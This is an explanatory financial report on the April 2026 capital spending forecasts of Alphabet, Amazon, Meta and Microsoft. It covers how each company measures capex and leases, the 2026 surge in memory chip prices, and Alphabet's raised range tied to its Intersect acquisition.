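# The 2026 capital spending forecasts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in April 2026

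## How the four companies count and forecast capital spending

On April 29, 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported their first-quarter results and said how much they expected to spend during the year on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. Alphabet, the parent of Google, forecast $180–190 billion on its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, forecast $125–145 billion, and Microsoft (2026) forecast roughly $190 billion. Amazon kept its plan to spend about $200 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon’s cloud sales are growing the most in 15 quarters*, 2026).

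All four companies are hyperscalers, which build and run data centers on the largest scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent much of that capacity to other businesses as cloud services, while Meta runs its data centers mainly for its own apps. Most of their capital spending goes to compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. Journalists and analysts routinely add the four forecasts together. The total is $725 billion using the highest figure for each company, but it is a little misleading because the companies do not all count the same things.

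Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year. It excludes salaries and electricity bills, which a company subtracts from its profit in the period when it incurs them. Capex rises when suppliers raise their prices, even if the number of machines stays the same. The companies often mention "component pricing", which is what they pay for hardware parts, especially memory chips, when they explain their 2026 figures.

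A company's public forecast of its own revenue or capex is called guidance. The company may revise it each quarter and has no obligation to meet it. Microsoft opened its April call by disclaiming "any duty to update" its forward-looking statements, and Meta put a similar disclaimer in its release. Alphabet and Meta gave ranges, whereas Microsoft and Amazon gave single round numbers. A sum of the "top ends" therefore combines the upper limits from two companies with something closer to a best guess from the other two. Amazon also leaves capex out of its formal guidance, which in its April release gave ranges only for the next quarter's net sales and operating income (Amazon, 2026). It had published its $200 billion capex forecast in February, with its 2025 results.

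### Why capex reaches profit slowly

When a company buys a server, it records the server as an asset on its balance sheet and charges a share of the cost against profit in each year it expects to use the machine. The yearly share is called depreciation, and the number of years is the asset's useful life. Alphabet's servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40 years, according to company remarks that the blogger Charles Fitzgerald quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

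If a company spends $6 billion on servers with a six-year life and $4 billion on buildings with a 20-year life in one year, its capex that year is $10 billion. Once everything is running, depreciation is $1 billion a year for the servers and $0.2 billion a year for the buildings. This lowers annual profit by $1.2 billion for six years and by $0.2 billion for the next fourteen. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so a company can spend cash on a half-built data center for a long time before that spending reduces profit.

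Amazon's accounts show how far depreciation lags behind capital spending. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the detailed quarterly report that US companies file with the securities regulator, lists first-quarter capex of $43.2 billion. It also lists $12.8 billion of depreciation and amortization on property and equipment, up from $9.1 billion a year earlier. Much of the $12.8 billion is for assets that Amazon bought in earlier years, and Amazon has yet to charge most of the $43.2 billion against profit. Similarly, on its balance sheet for March 31, Microsoft (2026) valued its property and equipment at $283.2 billion, after subtracting $111.7 billion of accumulated depreciation. It had therefore charged only about 28% of the original cost of those assets against profit.

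How quickly capital spending reduces profit depends on what a company buys. Microsoft splits its capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors that it replaces after some years, and long-lived assets, the buildings and sites that it expects to earn from for 15 years or more. About two thirds of its first-quarter capex went to short-lived assets. Spending on chips reduces profit much sooner than spending on buildings, so two companies with equal capex can have quite different depreciation expenses three years later. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in April to expect continuing pressure on profit from higher depreciation and from data center running costs such as energy.

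Cash leaves the company much earlier, so investors also follow free cash flow, which is the cash from operations minus the cash spent on capex. Alphabet took in $45.8 billion from operations in the first quarter and spent $35.7 billion on capex, which left free cash flow of $10.1 billion. Free cash flow can differ greatly from operating income. Over the twelve months to March 2026, Amazon reported operating income of $85.4 billion and free cash flow of $1.2 billion.

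The companies usually respond to worries about that gap by pointing to their backlog, the contracted revenue for services they have not yet delivered. Alphabet's Google Cloud had a backlog of $462 billion at the end of March and expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within 24 months. Microsoft calls its backlog "remaining performance obligation" and put the commercial part at $627 billion, with about a quarter due to become revenue within a year. Amazon reported a backlog of $364 billion, with an average of 5.5 years remaining on the contracts.

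The companies also measure their backlogs differently, as they do capex. Amazon counts only contracts with an original term of more than a year. Microsoft includes money that it has already billed but not yet earned. Alphabet includes sales of its own AI chips, which customers will install in their own data centers. Meta, which drew $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion in quarterly revenue from advertising, listed no backlog in its release. The reliability of a backlog also depends on the customers. Microsoft's backlog grew by 99% in a year including its contracts with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and by 26% excluding them.

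### Four measures of capex

Most of the differences between the capital spending figures come from leases. A company can build a data center, buy one, or sign a long lease for one. US accounting rules divide these leases into finance leases, which are close to purchases, and operating leases, which are closer to renting. A lease counts as a finance lease if, for example, it covers most of the building's remaining useful life or commits the tenant to payments worth nearly the building's full price. The tenant then records the building much as if it owned it, along with a matching debt.

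None of the four companies counts operating leases as capex, so their capex figures leave out a good deal of capacity. In the first quarter, Amazon leased $6.2 billion of assets under operating leases, compared with $1.6 billion of property and equipment under finance leases. It had also committed to $106.3 billion of payments on leases that had not yet begun. These leases cover warehouses, offices and shops as well as data centers.

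Amazon reports "cash CapEx", which is the cash it paid for property and equipment minus what it received from selling such assets and from incentives, including those its equipment vendors pay. In the first quarter it paid $44.2 billion and received $1.0 billion, which gives the $43.2 billion above. The measure excludes finance leases. Amazon lists the $1.6 billion of property it acquired under them in a supplementary table, and includes the $0.5 billion of lease principal it repaid in its financing payments, next to repayments of debt.

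Because the measure counts cash payments, it also misses equipment that Amazon has received but not yet paid for. The amount owed on such equipment rose by $9.9 billion in the quarter. Amazon says it added $54.8 billion to its property and equipment in that period, 27% more than its headline capex. The cash figure, the finance leases and the increase in the amount owed add up to within $0.1 billion of that total. Not all of the additions were for AI. About three quarters went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud business, and the rest to other operations, including stores and warehouses.

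Alphabet uses the simplest measure, counting the cash it pays for property and equipment without subtracting sale proceeds or adding leases. Meta starts from the same line of the cash flow statement and adds the principal it repays on finance leases. In the first quarter, that meant $19.00 billion of purchases plus $0.84 billion of principal, or $19.84 billion. Meta says the two items together represent the property and equipment it needs for its business, whether or not it uses a finance lease to get them. That is reasonable, though the principal it repays in a year is a poor guide to how many new leases it took on.

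Microsoft uses the broadest definition of capex of the four. It counts the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins, and it counts equipment on delivery, even if payment comes later. Its first-quarter capex was $31.9 billion, or $27.2 billion without the $4.7 billion of finance leases, which were mainly for large data center sites. Microsoft nevertheless paid $30.9 billion in cash for property and equipment, because delivery and payment dates differed. The $31.9 billion and $30.9 billion totals were close partly by chance. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, warned on the call that finance leases make quarterly capex more variable, since each is counted in full in a single quarter.

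Microsoft's fiscal year ends on June 30, so its third quarter of fiscal 2026 ran from January to March 2026, the same months as the other companies' first quarter. The cash flow statement in Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q3* (2026) shows $80.1 billion of additions to property and equipment over nine months, but Microsoft spent $49.3 billion of that between July and December 2025. Its $190 billion forecast is for calendar year 2026, which includes the second half of fiscal 2026 and the first half of fiscal 2027, and covers the same twelve months as the other three companies' forecasts.

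### One lease, counted four ways

Suppose that each company signs a 15-year finance lease on the same data center, beginning on January 1. The lease is worth $10 billion, meaning that all its future payments together have that value today at an interest rate of 4% a year. (The finance leases on Amazon's books have an average of 12.8 years to run, at 3.6%.) If the company makes one equal payment P at the end of each year, then, in billions of dollars:

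10 = P × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.04

This gives a yearly payment of about $0.90 billion. In the first year, $0.40 billion of that is interest (4% of the $10 billion owed) and the other $0.50 billion repays principal.

Microsoft would record $10 billion of capex on the day the lease begins and nothing in the fourteen years after. Meta would record $0.50 billion in the first year and slightly more each year as the interest shrinks, reaching a total of $10 billion with the last payment. Amazon and Alphabet would record none of it. The choice of lease term and interest rate hardly affects the comparison. With Amazon's averages, Meta would record about $0.63 billion in the first year. The table compares the lease with a cash purchase and an operating lease of the same value.

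| First-year capex | Cash purchase for $10 billion | Finance lease worth $10 billion | Operating lease worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Alphabet | $10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | $10 billion | about $0.5 billion | 0 |
| Microsoft | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |

The companies rank differently on free cash flow. To calculate it, Microsoft subtracts from operating cash flow only the cash it paid for property and equipment, not its broader measure of capex. For the quarter, it reported free cash flow of $15.8 billion, which is $46.7 billion from operations less $30.9 billion for property and equipment. The lease that adds $10 billion to Microsoft's capex would therefore reduce its free cash flow in the first year by only the $0.40 billion of interest, the same as at Amazon and Alphabet. Meta's free cash flow would fall by $0.90 billion because Meta also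 subtracts the principal. An operating lease with the same yearly payment would reduce free cash flow by $0.90 billion at all four companies, because rent is already deducted from operating cash flow.

Any total for the four companies therefore combines different measures: cash payments at Alphabet, cash payments net of sales and incentives at Amazon, cash payments plus lease principal at Meta, and deliveries plus the full value of finance leases at Microsoft. The lease rules made little difference in the first quarter. Replacing Microsoft's capex with its cash payments would lower the combined $130.65 billion by about $1 billion. The timing of when equipment is counted mattered more. Counting Amazon's equipment on arrival, as Microsoft does, would raise the total by $9.9 billion.

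Microsoft later lengthened the useful lives it assumes for its data centers, which made more of its future leases operating leases. According to BTW Media, this lowered its 2026 capex forecast from roughly $190 billion to roughly $175 billion with no change in planned investment. Outside tallies can also mix measures. In one post, Fitzgerald adds finance leases to Amazon's quarterly spending but uses the company's cash forecast, which excludes them.

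## The forecasts of early 2026 and the rise in memory prices

The four companies spent about $410 billion on capex in 2025, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Amazon spent the most, at $128.3 billion, after subtracting the $3.5 billion it received from sales and incentives from the $131.8 billion it paid for property and equipment (Amazon, 2026). Alphabet spent $91.4 billion and Meta $72.2 billion. Microsoft reports by fiscal year, but the newsletter Trader Insights Media put the company's April forecast of $190 billion at 61% above its 2025 spending, which implies about $118 billion for 2025.

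Amazon's capex rose by 65% in 2025 and Meta's by 84%. Alphabet's rose by 74%, from $52.5 billion in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Between January 28 and February 5, 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each forecast another large increase, while Microsoft gave no figure for the year.

| Capex, in billions of dollars | 2025 | First forecast for 2026 | Date of forecast | Increase on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
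| Amazon | 128.3 | about 200 | February 5 | 56% |
| Alphabet | 91.4 | 175–185 | February 4 | 91–102% |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | January 28 | 59–87% |
| Microsoft | about 118 | none | – | – |

### The reasons the companies gave

Meta (2026) attributed its increase to its core business and to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI research group it had started building about six months earlier. Even the low end of its range was above the $110.7 billion that analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On the call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said demand for compute inside the company had grown faster than supply. Li expected the shortage to last through much of 2026, until more of Meta's own facilities came online. In the meantime, Meta was renting capacity from cloud providers, which counts as an expense and so falls outside the capex forecast. Li also said Meta was still considering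 its options for new capacity, which may be why its range was $20 billion wide.

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Ashkenazi listed several uses for the money. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, needed compute to develop its most advanced models. Google's consumer services needed it to improve users' experience and advertisers' returns, and cloud customers were asking for more than Google could supply. Some of the money would also go to Other Bets, the group of ventures that includes the self-driving car company Waymo. A month later, at a Morgan Stanley conference, Ashkenazi said that about half of the year's machine learning compute, or slightly more, would go to the cloud business.

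Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expected the company to remain short of capacity all year despite the doubled budget. Its capacity in 2026 depended mostly on what it had ordered and started building in earlier years, and supply chain lead times were getting longer.

Ashkenazi warned in February that the supply of parts, their prices and the timing of payments could all change the final figure. Alphabet (2026) told the Morgan Stanley conference that it spent $91 billion in 2025, over 20% more than its early guidance of about $75 billion. Faster construction or earlier chip deliveries can bring spending forward, and delays can push it into the next year. Demand in 2025 was also higher than Alphabet expected, and it tried to invest more in response. Ashkenazi said there is a limit to how much a company can add within the same year, because data centers take time to build and components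 take time to order.

Amazon's forecast was also well above the $160 billion or so that Wall Street had expected, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. Chief executive Andy Jassy cited strong demand for existing services and opportunities in "AI, chips, robotics, and low earth orbit satellites". The total also covers Amazon's stores and warehouses, but GeekWire reported that Jassy said most of it was for AWS, including some for non-AI cloud work. Amazon listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its outlook.

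Amazon's operations brought in $139.5 billion of cash in 2025, Alphabet's $164.7 billion and Meta's $115.8 billion. Amazon and Alphabet each planned to spend more than this on capex in 2026, as did Meta at all but the very bottom of its range. Amazon's free cash flow had already fallen from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Li expected Meta's business to generate enough cash in 2026 to pay for the investment, but said the company would keep looking for outside financing and might eventually owe more than it held in cash. Meta had raised $29.9 billion of long-term debt in the last quarter of 2025.

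### Microsoft before April

Microsoft had given investors much less detail. In October 2025 it reported capex of $34.9 billion for July to September and said that capex would grow faster in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, but it did not say how much faster. Hood explained that the company had been short of capacity for many quarters and that she had expected it to catch up, but it was not doing so.

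On January 28, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $37.5 billion for October to December. About two thirds of this was for short-lived assets, up from about half in July to September. Hood expected that share to stay about the same and total capex to fall in the next quarter, because of normal variation in construction and the timing of finance leases. Microsoft gave no other guidance on capex.

Investors wanted to know what the spending was producing. A Morgan Stanley analyst told Hood that capex was growing faster than expected and that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, was perhaps growing a little more slowly than expected. Hood replied that Microsoft first allocated new chips to its own AI products, such as the Copilot assistants, and to research, and Azure got the rest. Hood said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the AI processors that came online between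 July and December. The reported figure was 39%, so the difference may have been small.

A Bernstein analyst was also concerned that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while its contracted revenue had an average of only about two and a half years to run. Hood answered that shorter contracts for office software pulled the average down, and that customers had already contracted for much of the AI hardware for most of its useful life. This is a fair answer on the length of the contracts, but it doesn't address the reliance on OpenAI, which alone accounted for about 45% of the backlog.

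Microsoft gave no forecast, so analysts made their own. Their average estimate was $152 billion according to Tom's Hardware, or $154.6 billion according to Trader Insights Media. Both figures are close to the $150 billion obtained by multiplying Microsoft's spending in the latest quarter by four, so analysts in effect expected the company to keep spending at about the pace it had reached at the end of 2025. That was a cautious assumption, because Microsoft's spending had risen from an implied $46 billion or so in the first half of 2025 to $72.4 billion in the second half.

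Hood gave one more hint in January, saying that rising memory prices "would impact capital expenditures".

### Why memory became expensive

Servers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on, and NAND flash stores data when the power is off, usually in solid-state drives. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed next to the processor so that data can move quickly between the memory and the processor. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM and had about 90% of DRAM sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) by the market research firm TrendForce.

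Demand from data centers started the rise in memory prices. AI processors had already created a large market for HBM, which Micron expected to grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, according to Futurum's *Micron Technology Q1 FY 2026 Sets Records; Strong Q2 Outlook*. Cloud companies then began to need far more ordinary memory too. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) traces this to the spread of inference, or running finished AI models for users. Cloud companies were adding general-purpose servers for inference alongside their specialized AI servers, so they began to order server modules of many sizes as well as HBM and the largest modules.

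Meanwhile, HBM was taking up factory space. HBM needs roughly three times as much manufacturing capacity as the same amount of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, so shifting capacity to HBM reduces the total supply of memory. If a factory that can make 300 units of DDR5 moves a tenth of its capacity to HBM, it will make 270 units of DDR5 and about 10 of HBM.

Manufacturers also shifted ordinary DRAM production toward servers, where profits were higher, leaving less for PCs and phones. DRAM inventories fell even at the largest PC makers, which had secured allocations from suppliers, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). Some manufacturers switched NAND production lines to DRAM, which made NAND scarcer too.

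New factories could add little memory supply in 2026 because cleanrooms take a long time to build. TrendForce expected most of the year's growth in DRAM output to come from upgrading existing production lines, and it saw little chance of meaningful NAND expansion before late 2027 or 2028. In March, Micron's managers said they could meet only about half to two thirds of customer demand in the medium term, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, had reached 75%.

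Prices rose faster than forecasters had expected. TrendForce first predicted that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. On February 2 it raised that forecast to 90–95% and predicted a record increase of about 90% for server DRAM. Ordinary DRAM prices actually rose by 93–98%. At the end of March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a further rise of 58–63% in the second quarter. The increases became much smaller only in the third quarter, when TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) found that PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford.

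| Quarter of 2026 | Rise in ordinary DRAM prices | DRAM price level (end of 2025 = 100) | Rise in NAND prices | NAND price level (end of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | 193–198 | 55–60% (forecast) | 155–160 |
| Second | 58–63% (forecast) | 305–323 | 70–75% (forecast) | 264–280 |
| Third | 13–18% (forecast) | 345–381 | 10–15% (forecast) | 290–322 |

The price levels in the table compound the quarterly increases from the average price in the fourth quarter of 2025. On these figures, ordinary DRAM cost about three times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as it had two quarters earlier. These are market averages, and a large buyer may have paid more or less.

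Manufacturers were mostly charging more for memory rather than selling much more. The industry's DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter, from $53.6 billion to $97 billion, less than the rise in ordinary DRAM prices. However, TrendForce reports that contract prices for HBM fell in 2026, and by December 2025 Micron had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make the next year. The price increases that raised data center budgets were therefore in ordinary memory, although demand for HBM had helped to cause them.

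### How contracts pass the increase on

Large buyers negotiate prices directly with the manufacturers, and TrendForce's figures show how these contract prices change each quarter. In January, cloud companies and server makers in North America and China were still negotiating their annual supply agreements. Their competition for the same limited output drove up prices. By the end of March, TrendForce found cloud companies willing to pay more and sign long-term agreements to secure supply. Other customers then had to accept similar increases to get any memory.

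Micron also wanted longer commitments. Its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, from March, describe "strategic customer agreements" with specific multi-year commitments, which earlier long-term agreements had lacked. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June Micron had signed 16 of them, including with four large hyperscalers, though not necessarily the four companies covered here. The agreements run from 2026 through 2030 on "take-or-pay" terms, which oblige customers to pay for the agreed volume even if they don't take it. Customers had backed them with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit.

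Each agreement has a maximum and a minimum price. The maximum is close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026, after most of the increase had happened. It protects the customer if prices keep rising, but the customer may keep paying around three times the late-2025 price for years if memory stays scarce. If market prices fall, the customer benefits only until the price reaches the minimum.

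TrendForce expected that, from the third quarter, server DRAM prices would rise mainly for customers without long-term agreements and for those that needed more than their contracted volume. A hyperscaler that expands its building plans during the year may therefore pay the latest price for the extra memory, even if its original order has price protection.

Higher memory prices raise capital spending immediately but reduce profit only gradually, through depreciation. Hood told investors in January that the effect on Microsoft's cloud margins would build as the equipment depreciated over six years.

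The timing of the price increases probably affected the first forecasts. Meta and Microsoft held their calls on January 28, five days before TrendForce raised its first-quarter forecast. Neither company has published the memory prices it assumed. But a buyer that had budgeted for a 60% increase followed by stable prices would have been paying about twice its budgeted price by the second quarter. In April both companies cited component pricing to explain their higher figures, and Microsoft put the effect at $25 billion.

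### What analysts expected on the eve of April 29

On April 28, Udland (2026), in *The Only Number That Matters For 'Magnificent 7' Earnings This Week*, added up the high end of the estimates for the four companies and got $670 billion. The total included $185 billion for Alphabet and $135 billion for Meta (the tops of their ranges), $200 billion for Amazon, and $150 billion for Microsoft (its latest quarter multiplied by four). Investors would compare the new forecasts with this total a day later. Using the bottoms of Alphabet's and Meta's ranges would have given $640 billion.

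*Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) gave a lower figure, with analysts on average expecting hyperscaler capex of $622 billion in 2026, up from $379 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is $31 billion below the usual $410 billion, so Otto was probably using a narrower measure of capex. Microsoft's finance leases may explain much of the gap, since its capex exceeded its cash payments for property and equipment by $23.1 billion in the second half of 2025 alone. The expected growth was similar on both measures, at 64% from $379 billion to $622 billion and 63% from $410 billion to $670 billion.

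Analysts expected Meta to spend nearly $125 billion, the middle of its January range, so they were not counting on an increase. Investors had become wary of both Microsoft, whose shares had fallen by 21% since its January report, and Meta, whose shares had fallen by about 11% since October. Udland saw few signs that any of the four companies would cut back, given the recent results of chipmakers such as Nvidia and TSMC, but noted that the four were now borrowing to pay for the investment. Otto asked whether Meta and Microsoft would maintain their capital spending guidance, although Microsoft had not yet given any for the calendar year.

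## Alphabet: $180–190 billion

On April 29, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capex from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion. Ashkenazi said on the earnings call that the range had changed because it now included investment related to Intersect, an energy and data center developer that Alphabet had finished buying in March. Both ends rose by $5 billion, so the forecast for everything else was the same as in February.

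Ashkenazi also described very strong demand for AI compute, but gave it as the reason for expecting capex to "significantly increase" in 2027. Several press accounts combined the two statements and attributed the 2026 increase to AI demand.

### Why buying Intersect adds to capex

Intersect builds gas and renewable power plants beside data centers and other large users of electricity, so they depend less on the public grid. Google wanted more electricity for its data centers while aging US grids were struggling to meet demand, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Buy Intersect for $4.75 Billion in Power Race* (2025). Intersect's founder, Sheldon Kimber, who was selling the company at the time, argued that building data centers alongside renewables, batteries and flexible backup plants is the fastest and cheapest way to add power, according to Axios' *Google parent Alphabet buys data center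 and energy firm in $4.75B deal* (2025).

One of these large projects, Quantum, has 840 megawatts of solar panels and 1.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries, according to PPC Land's *Google buys Intersect for $4.75B to solve AI's power crisis*. The batteries can store about an hour and a half of the panels' full output, so a data center running day and night would also need gas or grid power.

Alphabet (2025) announced on December 22, 2025, that it would buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debt. Google already owned a minority stake. The deal included Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of energy and data center projects under development or construction with Google, including a combined site in Haskell County, Texas. It excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its California assets. Alphabet was therefore mostly buying unfinished projects, which would need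 a lot more money.

The deal closed on March 10 for $5.9 billion after adjustments. In its quarterly filing, Alphabet valued Intersect's property and equipment at $5.1 billion and recorded $2.2 billion of goodwill, the amount paid above the value of the identifiable assets minus liabilities. The price equals the sum of those two figures minus $1.2 billion of debt and $0.2 billion of other net liabilities.

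Alphabet does not count acquisitions as capex, so the extra $5 billion in the forecast does not include the purchase price of Intersect. Its first-quarter cash flow statement lists $33.6 billion of acquisitions separately from $35.7 billion of capex. The $33.6 billion also includes Wiz, a cloud security company that Alphabet bought for $29.5 billion the day after the Intersect deal closed.

The increase must therefore be for building work and equipment after the purchase. Intersect was a separate company until March, so its construction spending did not appear in Alphabet's capex until then. Some of the $5 billion may be for work that Intersect would have done anyway with other investors' money. In that case, the purchase mainly changed whose accounts record the spending.

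Ashkenazi did not break down the $5 billion, but the amount is plausible. In December 2024, Google, Intersect and the investment firm TPG announced a partnership that aimed for about $20 billion of investment in renewable power by the end of the decade, according to Axios. That is roughly $4 billion a year, though not all of it would come from Google.

Alphabet had already agreed to buy Intersect when it gave its first forecast on February 4, and expected to close the deal in the first half of the year. Ashkenazi's wording implies that the February range excluded Intersect because the purchase was not yet complete. Anyone who knew this could have expected some increase in April, regardless of demand.

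### Demand and the 2027 forecast

After giving the new range, Ashkenazi said Alphabet was seeing "unprecedented internal and external demand for AI compute resources". She said the growth of Google Cloud and the strong performance of Google's consumer and advertising services had reinforced the company's willingness to invest. As a result, it expected much higher capex in 2027. She gave no figure for that year but promised more detail on a later call.

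The broker TMGM's *Alphabet Q1 Revenue Jumps 22% as Analysts Bet on Google Cloud Growth* wrongly states that Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast "citing unprecedented demand for AI capabilities". *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the remarks on demand just before reporting the higher range and never mentions Intersect. It doesn't directly say that demand led to the increase, but most readers would infer it.

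S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026) also leaves out Intersect. It reports that Alphabet had increased capex in response to sustained AI and cloud demand. That fairly summarizes what Ashkenazi told an analyst about the past several years, but it does not explain the change in April. MarketBeat cited Intersect as the reason for 2026 and demand as the reason for 2027.

SiliconANGLE was right to link Alphabet's overall spending to rising demand for AI. The middle of the new 2026 range is about $94 billion above what Alphabet spent in 2025, and Intersect accounts for only $5 billion of the difference. Alphabet bought Intersect because AI data centers need power, so demand also contributed indirectly to the April increase.

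But nothing in Ashkenazi's explanation supports TMGM's suggestion that Alphabet raised its 2026 budget to meet new demand that had appeared since February. Doing so would also have been hard, because Ashkenazi had said in March that a company can add only a limited amount of capacity within the same year. Demand that appeared in early 2026 was more likely to affect the 2027 budget.

Ashkenazi did not mention component pricing either. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, asked whether Alphabet's comments on 2026 and 2027 capex allowed for rising supply-chain prices. Pichai replied that the company was "factoring that into any commentary we give", but did not give an amount. The price of ordinary DRAM had nearly doubled during the first quarter, yet Alphabet's forecast had not changed apart from Intersect. Alphabet may have already allowed for the increase in its February forecast, or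 the $10 billion range may have been wide enough to absorb it. It may also have been getting fewer machines for the same money.

Analysts had expected $179.3 billion for the year on average, according to S&P Global, slightly less than even the bottom of the new range. In July, Alphabet raised the range again, to $195–205 billion, as Sophia and Cai (2026) reported for Reuters.

### What Alphabet spent in the first quarter

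Alphabet's first-quarter capex more than doubled from a year earlier. Cash from operations grew much more slowly, and free cash flow fell by almost half.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 36.2 | 45.8 | +27% |
| Capex | 17.2 | 35.7 | +107% |
| Free cash flow | 19.0 | 10.1 | −47% |
| Depreciation of property and equipment | 4.5 | 6.5 | +44% |

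Ashkenazi said the "overwhelming majority" of the $35.7 billion went to technical infrastructure, Alphabet's term for its data centers and the equipment in them. About 60% of the infrastructure spending went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment. Applied to the full $35.7 billion, those shares would be about $21 billion and $14 billion.

Alphabet's split differs slightly from Microsoft's division into short-lived and long-lived assets, because Alphabet put networking equipment in the 40% even though this equipment generally has the same six-year useful life as servers. More than 60% of Alphabet's spending will therefore depreciate quickly, and the share may be close to Microsoft's two thirds.

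To reach its full-year forecast, Alphabet would have to spend an average of $48–51 billion per quarter for the rest of the year, about 35–44% more than in the first quarter. First-quarter capex was slightly below analysts' expectations. S&P Global attributes this to the timing of chip deployments and construction milestones, but neither Ashkenazi nor Pichai gave that explanation on the call.

Alphabet had already committed much of the money. At the end of March it had $332.4 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, of which $138.0 billion was short-term. Most of this was for technical infrastructure and inventory, though the total also included energy contracts and content licenses. Alphabet had also signed leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun and would cost $75.6 billion over their terms. The capex forecast excludes these leases.

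Like Amazon, Alphabet had large unpaid bills that its cash measure of capex did not yet include. It owed $24.1 billion for property and equipment at the end of March, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier.

Over the twelve months to March, Alphabet's operations generated $174.4 billion in cash, less than the bottom of the 2026 capex range. Free cash flow was still $64.4 billion because the period included three quarters of 2025, when capex was much lower. If operating cash flow stayed the same, a year of capex in the forecast range would put free cash flow between minus $6 billion and minus $16 billion. Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, reported that free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter.

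The quarter's free cash flow of $10.1 billion also fell far short of the $33.6 billion that Alphabet spent on acquisitions. Alphabet borrowed $31.1 billion by issuing bonds, including some in sterling due in 2126. It bought back no shares, compared with $15.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. These decisions kept its cash and marketable securities at $126.8 billion, unchanged from the end of December. In June it turned to selling shares, which Ehsan (2026), in *$190 Billion and Climbing*, took as a sign of still higher capex.

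### The case for spending more

Google Cloud's growth was Alphabet's best justification for its spending. The division's revenue rose 63% to $20.0 billion, while analysts had expected growth of 50.1%, according to Sriram and Cai of Reuters. This was the fastest growth since Alphabet began reporting the division's revenue separately in 2020. Alphabet's shares rose by more than 6% in after-hours trading. Cloud operating income tripled to $6.6 billion, and the operating margin, the share of revenue left as operating profit, rose from 17.8% to 32.9%.

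AI products contributed most to the growth. Pichai said revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models had increased nearly 800% in a year, but he did not say how large that revenue was. Customers were also renting more AI chips, both Nvidia's and Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs).

The higher margin is good evidence that Google can sell AI services at a profit, but it does not yet reflect the full cost of the new equipment. At the end of March, $108.6 billion of Alphabet's property and equipment was not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion three months earlier. Part of the increase probably came from Intersect's unfinished projects. Google Cloud will bear part of the depreciation once these assets come into use.

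The cloud business is still much smaller than Google Services, which includes Search, YouTube and subscriptions and pays for most of the investment. Google Services earned $40.6 billion of operating income in the quarter. Its revenue grew 16%, and Search revenue grew 19%. Alphabet's net income rose 81% to $62.6 billion, but that is a poor measure of what the company can afford because it includes $36.9 billion of gains on shareholdings, most of them unrealized.

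"We are compute constrained in the near term", Pichai told analysts, adding that Google Cloud's revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. He did not estimate the lost revenue, but his claim is consistent with Alphabet's accounts. The original cost of technical infrastructure in service rose by only $14.2 billion during the quarter, well under half of Alphabet's capex. Much of the money had gone into unfinished construction and equipment that was not yet installed.

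The shortage also depends on how Alphabet divides its compute. When Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson asked about this, Pichai said planning starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train its most advanced models. Google then allocates the rest among Search, YouTube, cloud customers and other uses, based on long-range plans and expected returns on investment. Google Cloud could presumably have sold more if Alphabet had given less compute to its own research and products, though weaker models would eventually have hurt the cloud business too.

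Although it was short of compute, Alphabet was also about to start selling TPUs to a few customers for use in their own data centers. Pichai said that some customers, such as financial trading firms and AI developers, want the chips on their own sites, and that the extra volume gives Google economies of scale. The buyers also provide the buildings and power, which Google would otherwise have to find.

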